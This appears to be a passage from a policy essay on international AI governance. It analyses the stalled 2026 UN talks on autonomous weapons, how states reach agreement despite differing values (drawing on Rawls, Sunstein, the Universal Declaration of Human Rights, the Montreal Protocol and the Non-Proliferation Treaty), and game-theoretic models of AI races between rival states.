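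In September 2026 the CCW's expert group finished its work. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) presented the result as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty, because nearly 130 countries had agreed on a text defining the weapons. But Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, calls the group's report heavily watered down. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for new international law, so this judgement should be treated with some caution. Still, the article gives an unusually detailed record of what happened next.

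The convention's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, and on the first day Russia blocked the agenda. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating a binding protocol. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) cites a count by Stop Killer Robots of 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The proposal set a deadline of 2028, and a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. As Løvold tells it, the wording then changed as follows:

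- By Thursday evening, delegates had put the main parts of the proposal in square brackets, the diplomatic sign for words not yet agreed. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate".
- On Friday afternoon, a new draft suggested a "framework protocol" that would mostly specify and codify existing law. Hardly anyone seemed to know what a framework protocol was.
- That night, the majority accepted a plain "protocol", then an instrument with both binding and non-binding provisions that would presumably be a protocol, and then the same instrument without the presumption.
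- At about 2:00 on Saturday, the text proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions".
- By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

The expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument, and states will decide only afterward whether it is binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, who called the result a "significant achievement" but said that people could see the glass as half full or half empty. Three days later, Guterres again called for urgent negotiations on a binding treaty.

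Jurist reports that the United States, one of the two main objectors, preferred voluntary norms. Russia, the other, raised procedural objections and argued that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. Most governments replied that the drafters of those laws did not have automated targeting in mind. The two sides therefore disagreed partly about how to define the problem, but the consensus rule allowed the objectors to block agreement. In the General Assembly, more than 150 states had voted against Russia's position each time.

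States that want a treaty on autonomous weapons can negotiate one outside the convention, as supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines did in the 1990s. They would probably get stronger wording, but if the United States and Russia did not join, the treaty would not restrict two of the leading developers of these weapons.

### Telling values from interests

The weapons talks suggest that military interests, rather than different values, may cause deadlock. A government that expects to benefit from a weapon has good reason to present its objection to limits as a matter of principle, legal doctrine or procedure. We would expect governments to behave differently depending on which explanation is right. If military interest is decisive, work on shared values would be wasted, and negotiators should look for bargains instead.

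| Evidence to look for | If values decide | If military interests decide |
|---|---|---|
| Countries with similar values and different arsenals | They vote together | They vote apart |
| Countries with different values and similar arsenals | They vote apart | They vote together |
| Negotiators remove the morally disputed words | The objection fades | The objection lasts as long as the text might limit weapons |
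| A country acquires the weapon | Its position stays the same | Its position changes |

Differences in values explain the dispute over cloning fairly well. Allied states with large biotechnology industries, such as the United States, Britain, Germany and Japan, split their votes. The United States and Germany supported a wider ban even though their own scientists might have gained from the research, which Germany already forbade at home. The dispute also concerned one moral question, the status of the embryo, and the subject had no military importance. Commercial hopes may have influenced some of the countries that voted no, but they can't explain why other countries with similar industries voted yes.

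Military interests explain votes on weapons better than values do. In 2025 the UN General Assembly demanded that humans keep control of nuclear weapons when states add AI to their command systems. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea all voted no, although their political values are very different. They are six of the world's nine nuclear-armed states. Of the other 184 UN members, three voted no (Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic).

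The nuclear powers more likely voted that way because they did not want the General Assembly setting terms for their arsenals than because they cared little about human control. Britain, France and the United States had publicly promised in 2022 to keep humans in charge of nuclear decisions, and the American and Chinese presidents affirmed the same principle in 2024.

At the review conference, Russia kept objecting after the draft stopped promising a treaty, and its head of delegation reportedly had no instructions to accept "negotiations" of any kind. If Russia had been objecting to one moral claim, its objection should have weakened when that claim was dropped. Russia was also open about its interests. In the working paper it cited at the conference, it had argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

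Most of the moral language came from the other side, but it is also weak evidence of values. None of the seven states that proposed negotiations is a leading military power, so they would lose little from a ban. Belgium, a NATO ally, and New Zealand share many political values with the United States but disagreed with it on this question, which fits the explanation that states follow their interests. Stronger evidence of sincere conviction would be a state giving up a weapon that it already had and could use.

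The 2023 votes don't fit either explanation neatly. According to Human Rights Watch, India, which voted no, and China, Iran, Israel and Türkiye, which abstained, had all been investing heavily in autonomous weapons and other military AI. This looks like military interest, since Iran and Israel agree on very little else. But Mali voted no without any comparable programme, and the United States voted yes despite having one of the world's largest. Agreeing to a report requires little of a government, so it could vote for the resolution out of principle or politeness without giving up any drones. Signing REAIM's voluntary declaration also requires little. Britain and France signed it in 2026, a few months after voting against the resolution that concerned their own nuclear forces.

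The American reversal is the hardest evidence to fit into a single explanation. American values and the American arsenal changed little between the votes of 2024 and 2025, but a new administration took office. It opposed the resolution on autonomous weapons, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* records that the United States and Russia also opposed a general resolution on military AI, which passed the disarmament committee by 166 votes to 5. The new administration may have thought that the weapons mattered more, or it may have objected in principle to international bodies writing rules for the United States. The objection in principle would be a value, but one about sovereignty rather than autonomous weapons. Votes alone can't distinguish between these motives. It would help to know whether the administration also rejects international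 rules that require no sacrifice from it, and whether it would accept a binding rule that favoured the American military.

Military interest is probably the main reason the weapons talks have stalled, while the cloning talks failed mainly because of a moral disagreement. An AI treaty could face both problems. Negotiators might do best to leave out rules on what chatbots may say, which resemble the cloning dispute. Rules on military systems or compute are more like the weapons dispute, where leaving out the moral language did not satisfy Russia. A country with a lead will want something in return for giving it up.

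When the expert group finishes its work in 2028, Ireland and Poland will be useful to compare. Both are EU democracies with a strong Catholic tradition, and both voted for the cloning declaration. But Ireland is neutral and co-sponsored the proposal for a weapons treaty, while Poland borders Russia and Belarus and is arming quickly. If they vote differently on a binding text, security will explain the split better than values. Britain and the United States would be a similar pair for a limit on compute, because they have much in common politically but own very different numbers of chips.

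## How states agree without sharing values

Governments often sign treaties with governments whose values they reject. The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about property, religion and free speech, yet in 1968 both signed a treaty to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Philosophers and lawyers have described how such agreement is possible, and diplomats have several tools for producing it, each of which overcomes only some obstacles.

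### Rawls and Sunstein

In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, Rawls (1987) asked how people with irreconcilable religions and philosophies could live under one constitution for generations. His answer was that each group could accept the same principles of justice for reasons drawn from its own beliefs. One citizen might support religious toleration because her faith requires it, and another because he follows Kant or Mill in valuing individual freedom.

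Rawls contrasted an overlapping consensus with a modus vivendi, an arrangement that rivals keep only while it suits them. His typical example was a treaty between two states with opposed interests. To tell the two apart, he asked what would happen if the balance of power changed. Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century both believed that a ruler should suppress heresy, so any toleration between them would have ended once either side became dominant. In an overlapping consensus, a group that gained power would keep the rules because it believes in them.

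An AI treaty would probably fail this test. A government that accepted a ceiling on compute because it was behind might abandon the ceiling once it was ahead, and the leader is only months ahead. Rawls was also writing about citizens of a democracy, who can draw on a shared political tradition. He left relations between states for later, so applying his idea to the United States and China takes it beyond the case he was addressing.

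Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, describes a less demanding kind of agreement. People in a legal dispute often have to settle a case despite their philosophical differences, so they agree on the result and a narrow reason for it without agreeing on a deeper principle. If they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more specific.

Suppose two governments agree that AI must never launch a nuclear weapon. One believes a human must answer for every decision to kill, while the other merely thinks the software is unreliable. They have an incompletely theorised agreement, and the second government may want to end it when better software appears. If both believed in human responsibility, one for religious reasons and the other because of a secular theory of justice, they would have an overlapping consensus, and better software would give neither a reason to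 end the agreement. Their shared principle would also help them decide cases the ban did not mention, such as an AI system that only recommends a launch.

| | What the parties share | Why each accepts it | If the balance of power changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modus vivendi | The terms of a bargain | It gains from the bargain | The stronger side may leave |
| Incompletely theorised agreement | A particular rule or result | Its own reasons, moral or practical | It depends on those reasons |
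| Overlapping consensus | Moral principles | Its own moral beliefs | The agreement should survive |

Most treaties between rivals are a modus vivendi in Rawls's sense. He thought such an arrangement could become firmer over time, as religious toleration did, although toleration took generations. In the meantime, he advised states to choose terms that neither side would gain by breaking, and to make sure both sides knew this.

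### Silence about reasons

The simplest method is to leave the reasons out of the text. The drafters of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights did this in 1948. A draft of the first article said that human beings were "endowed by nature with reason and conscience". At a committee meeting on 7 October, the Belgian delegate warned that "by nature" could lead to long philosophical arguments, according to the minutes (United Nations, 1948). Brazil had already proposed an amendment saying that God created people in his own image.

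National History Day's *The Origin of Human Rights*, a student project, quotes the Chinese delegate, P. C. Chang, as replying that without the two words, believers could still find the idea of God in the article and people with other views could accept it too. Delegates removed the words by 29 votes to 4, with 9 abstentions, according to Columbia University's *Article 1*. Chang then tried to remove "reason and conscience", but Charles Malik of Lebanon wanted the article to say what distinguishes people from animals, and those words stayed.

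Chang and Malik disagreed about where rights come from. *P.C. Chang and Charles Malik* (Roth, 2023) reports that Malik based them on belief in God and on natural law, the idea that morality is part of the nature of things. Chang drew on Chinese philosophy and American pragmatism, and wanted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to be neutral between religions. Both could defend human dignity from within their own traditions, and Roth likens Chang's approach to an overlapping consensus. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) instead cites the Declaration as an incompletely theorised agreement, in which the parties accept a text without agreeing on the reasons for it. Roth's comparison fits Chang and Malik, who both believed in what they were writing, but it is less clear that every government that voted for the Declaration believed in it.

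The 1948 agreement on human rights probably owed more to careful drafting than to an existing moral unity. People who claim that the world's cultures already agreed usually cite a survey of thinkers that UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, carried out in 1947 and 1948. Goodale, in *Introduction for Letters to the Contrary*, went through the archives and found the claim implausible. UNESCO had published 30 of the replies. Goodale found 22 more, along with letters from people who had refused to take part, some because they thought the whole idea was out of date.

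Forty-eight states voted for the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, none voted against it and eight abstained (United Nations, 1948). EBSCO, a reference publisher, attributes South Africa's abstention to the provisions on racial discrimination, and Saudi Arabia's to those on women's rights and the right to change one's religion. These governments objected to the rights themselves, so leaving the reasons for those rights unstated could not win them over.

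The Soviet Union and its allies also abstained. In the debate on 9 December, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Vyshinsky, complained that the text was abstract and did nothing to ensure that anyone would apply it (United Nations, 1948). He argued that freedom of expression meant little to workers without printing presses, and that the article on it would also protect fascist propaganda. He and the Western delegates could both support "freedom of expression" and still disagree about what it required a government to do.

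That disagreement returned when governments tried to make the rights binding. Émile Saint-Lot of Haiti, who presented the Declaration, called it a kind of common denominator and said that a convention to put it into effect was urgent. The General Assembly took another 18 years to adopt binding terms, and by then it had divided the rights between two treaties, one on civil and political rights and the other on economic, social and cultural rights. The United States has ratified only the first, and China only the second.

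### Ambiguity and narrow scope

Negotiators can also leave the rule itself open to different readings, as they did with the word "inasmuch" in the cloning declaration. UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* contains several examples. All 193 member states, including China and Russia, adopted it in November 2021. The United States, which had left UNESCO in 2018, was not a member at the time. It rejoined in 2023 and is due to leave again at the end of December 2026.

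The recommendation opposes the use of AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. It also advises that, as a rule, people should not hand life-and-death decisions to AI systems. But it sets no threshold for "mass" surveillance, so a government that films everyone in a province can describe the cameras as targeted policing. The phrase "as a rule" also allows exceptions, and states apply the whole recommendation voluntarily. Russia accepted the advice on life-and-death decisions in 2021, but in 2026 it blocked talks on a binding rule about autonomous weapons.

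China's conduct has also differed from its stated principles. In *The Bumpy Road Toward Global AI Governance*, Gabbott quotes the 2019 Beijing AI Principles, which call for respect for privacy, dignity and freedom, and points out that China has used AI surveillance against minorities.

An ambiguous text can still be useful. UNESCO has helped dozens of governments review their AI laws and institutions against its recommendation, and a government with no AI policy may learn a lot from the review. The ambiguity becomes a problem when someone has to decide whether a government has broken the rule.

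Another way to avoid a dispute is to narrow the subject. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, at first covered only eight chemicals. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 bans the spread of nuclear explosives but allows nuclear power stations and even nuclear-powered submarines. Delegates who disagreed about the environment or war in general could still agree on these narrower rules.

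A narrow rule fails when technology changes in ways it doesn't cover. Many manufacturers replaced the chemicals restricted by the Montreal Protocol with hydrofluorocarbons, which do not harm the ozone layer but warm the climate, and in 2016 the parties had to amend the treaty to cover them. A ceiling on training compute would have the same weakness, because a company could stay under it and still get more out of the finished model by using more computing power to run it.

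Under the Montreal Protocol, a two-thirds majority of the parties voting can speed up cuts to a chemical already on the list, and the decision binds every party. The majority must include most of the developing countries and most of the developed countries that vote. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. An AI treaty could use the same two procedures, so that one objector could not block updates to a technical threshold. But a government with a large AI industry might refuse to join a treaty that let others outvote it.

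### Trading restraint for technology

A government that fully understands a rule and expects to lose from it wants something in return, however carefully the rule is worded. Negotiators may be able to offer it a concession in another policy area.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty relies on an exchange of this kind. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections of their nuclear material. In return, Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy and to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge. Under Article VI, every party promises to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. This promise mainly concerns the five states that exploded a nuclear device before 1967, which the treaty allows to keep their weapons for now.

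Governments could accept the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without agreeing on whether nuclear weapons are wrong. One might join because it thought the bomb immoral, and another because it wanted reactors and feared that its neighbour would build a bomb. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The treaty is only part of the reason, since American and Soviet protection also gave many allies less reason to build their own. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

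One weakness of the exchange is that the technology it offers can also be used to make weapons. The machines that enrich uranium for a power station can enrich it further for a bomb. Iran maintains that Article IV gives it a right to enrich uranium, and American governments have disputed this. The article doesn't mention enrichment. The dispute was still unsettled in June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites.

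The two sides also keep their promises at different times. States without nuclear weapons gave up the option of building them as soon as they joined the treaty, while the nuclear powers promised only to negotiate, with no deadline. Many of the states that had kept their promise lost patience and in 2017 helped create a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined.

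In an AI version of this bargain, countries that accepted limits might receive chips or access to the best models. This could address Pakistan's worry that slowing development would become a form of gatekeeping. But chips have the same drawback as enrichment machines, because a data centre that runs hospital software can also help train a forbidden model. Access to models over the internet would be safer, since the supplier could cut it off, but recipients would then depend on a foreign supplier, which many of them want to avoid.

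### Payments and trade penalties

The parties to the Montreal Protocol went further and combined payments with pressure. Their main target was chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals once common in refrigerators and spray cans, which destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. The treaty limits each country's consumption, which it calculates as:

consumption = production + imports − exports

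The Montreal Protocol weights each chemical by how much ozone it destroys. A tonne of CFC-11 counts as 1 and a tonne of CFC-115 as 0.6, so a government could cut whichever was easier to replace, as long as the weighted total came down. A limit on AI chips would need a similar scale, and analysts already measure different chips in H100-equivalents.

The treaty also accommodated different economic systems and levels of wealth. A special clause allowed the Soviet Union to finish the new factories in its five-year plan. Developing countries that used little of the chemicals had ten extra years to comply.

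Trade restrictions put pressure on countries to join the treaty. Members first stopped buying the listed chemicals from countries outside it, and later stopped selling to them. As more countries joined, those outside had fewer customers and suppliers.

China and India stayed out of the Montreal Protocol at first because rich countries had caused most of the damage to the ozone layer, and the two countries wanted help paying to repair it. In 1990 the parties set up a fund to cover developing countries' extra costs of switching to substitutes. It started with $160 million for three years, and the parties promised another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Every UN member now belongs, and *Lessons for COP30* credits the protocol with phasing out 98% of ozone-depleting substances.

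This was an easier problem than AI. A few companies made most of the chemicals, and the largest, DuPont, had supported international limits before the treaty existed. Hardly anyone regarded CFCs as a matter of principle. The fund only had to pay for new equipment and different refrigerants, whereas a country that gave up a lead in AI might lose military and commercial advantages worth far more than any fund could offer.

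Payments can fail for other reasons too. A government that expects to be paid for joining has a reason to exaggerate its reluctance. Money also does little to overcome a moral objection. Probably no sum would have persuaded the Holy See to accept research on human embryos.

Trade penalties might transfer better, because so few countries can make advanced chips. Members of an AI treaty could agree to sell chips only to one another. The United States already restricts sales to China, but there is no agreement that China could join to end the restrictions. Under the Montreal Protocol, any country could escape the trade measures by joining and following the rules. Without a similar option, chip controls can slow a rival but give it no reason to join a treaty.

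### Two arguments about AI

Stix and Maas address a disagreement among AI policy researchers, which is smaller than one between states. The researchers seemed to have split into two groups, one worried about present harms such as biased algorithms and the other about much more powerful systems in the future. Stix and Maas propose that the two groups work together on particular policies and leave the deeper disagreement open. They argue that this makes sense when the disagreement is unlikely to end soon and the practical need is urgent. For example, two researchers can support the same law against AI disinformation, one to protect the next election and the other so that people can still tell what is true in some later crisis.

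Stix and Maas support the proposal with examples from other technologies. In the 1950s and 1960s, a group of American natural and social scientists opposed anti-missile systems. They agreed on concrete policy goals and stayed in contact with American officials and Soviet scientists. Stix and Maas credit them with preparing the way for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002, about a decade after the Soviet Union collapsed, as Rawls would have expected of a modus vivendi.

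States have a harder time reaching agreement than researchers do. A researcher has little to gain by secretly breaking a pact to support disinformation rules, but a government that secretly broke a limit on AI training could gain a military advantage.

Stix and Maas warn that such agreements carry risks even among researchers. The partners may not discover the limits of their agreement until a new question divides them. An early compromise may also cut short a debate that would have led to a better policy. Worst of all, they may settle on a vague principle such as "responsible AI development", which discourages further argument without changing what anyone does. Stix and Maas therefore recommend agreeing on something concrete, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests.

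In *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-Cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (2020), Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, Jess Whittlestone and colleagues in Britain and China argue that mistrust and misunderstanding between cultures block cooperation more than basic disagreement about ethics does. As *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* explains, they think that to cooperate, countries need to decide together which matters call for a global standard, but can set their own standards for the rest.

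Gabbott illustrates the argument with China's 2017 AI development plan. In English translation, China aimed to become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, told an audience that year that the Chinese government had announced it would dominate the industry. Fu Ying, a former Chinese diplomat, later wrote that the plan meant "a" global centre, not the only one. Chinese has no word for "the", so a translator had to choose between "a" and "the". Few Western officials read Chinese, while many Chinese scholars read English, so such mistakes are more likely on the Western side.

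Gabbott also uses privacy as an example. The Chinese government reportedly banned more than 100 apps over privacy in 2019, while the United States has no general federal privacy law. The example corrects the mistaken assumption, held by many people in the West, that Chinese companies can collect whatever personal data they like. But the main Western objection is to surveillance by the Chinese state, and rules for companies don't answer it.

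Misunderstanding and mistrust also need different remedies. Better translation and more contact between scientists can clear up a misunderstanding. Gabbott mentions the Pugwash conferences, where American and Soviet scientists kept talking throughout the Cold War. But a government can fully understand its rival and still distrust it. Estimates of smuggled chips, for example, can give an American official a reason for distrust that better translation would not remove. There was also little sign of misunderstanding at the weapons conference in November 2026, where Russia understood the word "negotiate" and objected to what it meant.

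Newer research also gives more weight to real differences. In *Lost in Translation* (2026), many participants said that widely used AI ethics frameworks fail to carry over from one culture to another because they assume one view of harm and fairness. These are participants' opinions about ethics frameworks in general. They give us reason to doubt that a universal code of AI ethics would work, but they are little evidence about a ban on using AI to design a virus. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues could accept most of this criticism, since they leave room for local standards.

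### When the dispute returns

The main objection to all these methods is that vague texts only postpone the dispute until somebody tries to enforce them. The cases above largely support this. Governments fought over the meaning of human rights when they had to write binding treaties, and over Article IV when Iran began to enrich uranium. Rawls saw a similar problem inside a single country. He thought an agreement on principles was "worthless" unless people also agreed on how to assess evidence, because otherwise they could not tell whether anyone was following the principles. Similarly, a treaty against "unsafe" AI would achieve little until the parties agreed on which test results made a system unsafe.

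Postponing a dispute can still be worthwhile if governments use the time well. The Universal Declaration gave campaigners a text to quote during the 18 years before states adopted binding human rights treaties. The Non-Proliferation Treaty might have attracted fewer members if its drafters had tried to settle every question about enrichment in 1968.

AI leaves governments much less time to settle what a vague rule means. If the software tasks that AI agents can finish kept doubling in length every four to seven months, they would be 11 to 64 times as long after two years, the time that experts on autonomous weapons have for their next round of work. By the time governments agreed on a rule's meaning, the rule might no longer describe the systems in use.

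The objection applies much more to agreements with vague rules than to agreements that don't state their reasons. If two governments cap the compute in a training run, an inspector can check compliance by counting the chips, even if the governments never agree on why the cap is a good idea. The inspector has no comparable way to check a promise of "responsible" training.

### Which treaties have worked

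A clear, enforceable agreement might still fail to change what governments do. Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* summarises the broadest attempt to find out whether treaties do, a review they published with colleagues in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022. The team gathered 224 quantitative studies of treaties between more than two countries and used the 82 better ones for a statistical comparison. They converted each result to a common scale to compare, say, a change in trade with a change in child mortality.

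Only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved what their drafters intended. Those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security had no measurable effect on average. Some results were the opposite of what the drafters wanted. The studies linked the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to more child labour, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade to less. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic credit, knowing they will face few consequences for ignoring them.

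Outside trade and finance, the only design feature linked to better results was enforcement, which included measures such as financial sanctions and expulsion from a treaty's institutions. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency requirements made no measurable difference. This counts against AI proposals that rely on reporting and openness. But oversight under many human rights treaties is little more than a committee reading a government's report on itself, which is much weaker than sending inspectors into a data centre.

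The link between enforcement and success may not be causal. Governments may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to keep. If so, adding a penalty clause to another treaty would do less good than one would expect from the figures. Individual successes are also lost in the averages, such as the Montreal Protocol, an environmental treaty that used trade measures. And some treaties may have worked without a statistical study being able to detect it. For example, nobody can observe how many countries would have built nuclear weapons without the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

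The review also found signs that treaties achieved less when more countries negotiated them. Treaties negotiated through economic organisations had measurable effects, but those negotiated through UN agencies did not. Poirier and Hoffman think that large groups may weaken a text to reach consensus, much as the delegates in Geneva did with "negotiate".

Treaties seemed to have their largest effects around the time of signing, before they became legally binding. Poirier and Hoffman take this as a sign that governments influence one another during negotiations, which gives some support to ÓhÉigeartaigh's case for more contact. But some governments may simply have changed course first and signed afterwards.

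For AI, these results favour a small group of countries, a rule they can measure, and a penalty that would hurt, such as losing access to chips. The smallest useful group might be the United States and China. The review left out treaties between two countries, so it can't show how well such a deal would work. It would also be hard for either country to punish the other without hurting itself.

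## When a deal is worth more to rivals than a race

A treaty needs little enforcement if every member would rather keep it than break it. For rivals in AI, that preference depends on what each expects to gain from a race, how bad it would be if the other side won, and how likely a catastrophe is. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, is one way to weigh these factors.

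### Three games

Suppose two states, A and B, each decide whether to race to build superintelligence or hold back, without knowing what the other will do. Each ranks the four possible outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). In the tables below, A's ranking comes first in each cell and B's second. The rankings follow Kenneth Oye's *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (1985), an essay on how states cooperate with no authority above them.

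| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, A does better by racing no matter what B does. If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing instead of 3, and if B races, A gets 2 by racing instead of 1. B is in the same position, so both race, although both would prefer that neither did. They would gain from a treaty, but each would gain even more by breaking it while the other kept it.

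Such a treaty needs penalties, or a future long enough for the injured side to retaliate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a 1950 experiment in which two people played the game a hundred times in a row. Trading partners also deal with each other repeatedly, so a country that breaks a tariff agreement this year can expect retaliation next year. A race to superintelligence might have only one round, because the winner could become too powerful to punish.

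Governments can also change the payoffs. Robert Jervis's *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978) argues that cooperation is more likely when a state would lose little if the other side cheated. Finke's four-month notice period for leaving a compute ceiling is meant to limit that loss.

| Stag hunt | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

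The stag hunt is named after a story in which hunters surround a stag. If they all stay in place, they eat well, but if one runs after a rabbit, the stag escapes and the others go hungry. When AI development works this way, both states like joint restraint best, so neither wants to break a treaty that it expects the other to keep. But a state that expects the other to race will race too. The treaty can work without penalties as long as each side can convince the other that it is holding back.

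| Deadlock | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 2, 2 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 3, 3 |

In deadlock, both states prefer a race to joint restraint. They cannot both gain from a deal on restraint, so better wording or inspections would not help. One state with this preference is enough to prevent an agreement. The only remedy is to change what that state expects to gain, perhaps with a payment or evidence that the race is more dangerous than it thought.

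When governments fail to agree, Oye advises checking first whether they had anything to gain from agreeing, just as medical students are taught to consider common illnesses before rare ones. In the weapons talks of November 2026, Russia objected to one weakened draft after another, which looks more like deadlock than a prisoner's dilemma.

### Which game the AI race resembles

Researchers disagree about when a deal is worth more to rivals than a race. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between a baseline programme and a faster one that neglects risk. When the advantage of being first looks larger than the risks, the countries are likely to accelerate, and they can get stuck in a race that both would be better off leaving together. When the risks look larger, they may still race, but cooperation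 becomes more stable.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) think the race is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. People who favour racing tend to assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival. Katzke and Futerman argue that, on those same assumptions, a race would raise the risk of a war between great powers and of losing control of the AI, so states that want to survive should prefer to cooperate.

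Both descriptions can be right at different levels of risk, as a forum post called *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* shows. Let W be the value of winning, D the size of the loss in a catastrophe, and p the chance that the winner's AI causes one. If nobody builds superintelligence, each side gets 0. A state whose rival is holding back can expect (1 − p)W − pD from building, so it prefers to hold back as well when

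p > W / (W + D)

The threshold is 10% if a catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, and 50% if the two are equally large. Above the threshold, the race is a stag hunt. Below it, the race is usually a prisoner's dilemma, though it can be a deadlock if p is very low and winning is better than losing is bad. Two officials who disagree about which game they are in may therefore disagree about a fact, the size of p, or about how bad a catastrophe would be compared with how good winning would be.

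### Safety, speed and enmity

States and companies can also choose how careful to be while they race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. The model draws each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each team chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

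A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind which team succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The simplest case is one in which nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team lowers its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/µ. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and that victory is now more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

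s = µ / (en)

The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. More enmity (e) raises the risk because each team gains more by keeping its rivals from winning. More teams (n) also raise it, because each team is less likely to win, and so less likely to cause a disaster through its own carelessness, while the gain from cutting corners stays the same.

The following risks come from putting µ = 1 into the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues. They illustrate the model and are not forecasts.

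| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Information raises the danger because a team that knows a rival is close behind knows that a small cut in safety could decide the race. When all teams know one another's capabilities, the leading team sets its safety level at its lead divided by the enmity, e. If it is 0.2 ahead and enmity is at its maximum, it takes only a fifth of the possible precautions, and the chance of disaster is 80%. Adding teams can lower the risk, however, when teams know only their own capability and µ is large, because low-capability teams, which are the ones that take risks, are then less likely to win.

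This result seems to count against treaties that would have rivals show each other their progress, but it assumes that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes that assumption so that luck also affects who wins. In its model, states that discover they are close cut safety drastically, while states that discover they are far apart compete less. Public knowledge of capabilities was more dangerous than private knowledge only when small leads were very likely to decide the race.

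The Manhattan Project is an example of a race in which one side didn't know how far the other had got. Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. Nobody knows whether a lead of a few months in AI would be decisive, so models of such races don't show whether openness would make an AI race safer.

Enmity is also broader than a difference in values. A government may fear a rival's victory because it hates the rival's values, or because it expects the rival to take its territory. Either motive would raise e by the same amount, but each would take quite different diplomacy to reduce.

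### When the side that is behind takes more risk

The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose only once. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), two states decide in every period whether to deploy a technology or wait. A state that waits may learn how to make the technology safer, but its rival may deploy first. A state that deploys can use the most powerful version it knows how to build or, if it has learned enough, a weaker one that it understands better.

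The state that is behind has no such well-understood version to fall back on. If enmity is high and its crude version has a fair chance of working, it gambles on that version. Stafford and colleagues compare this dangerous laggard to a runner who can still win, but only by cutting a corner. In that case, catching up lets the state get the same performance more safely, and the overall risk falls. If enmity is moderate or its chances are poor, it waits, and catching up raises the risk.

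In their model, small safety improvements can also make a disaster more likely. In one example, with enmity at 0.3, the laggard can hold back if its most powerful version carries a risk of disaster between about 17% and 20%. Below 17%, both states always deploy the most powerful version they have. Lowering the risk from 18% to 16% could therefore increase the overall chance of disaster. Large improvements are safer to share than small ones because they can outweigh the extra risks that states take in response.

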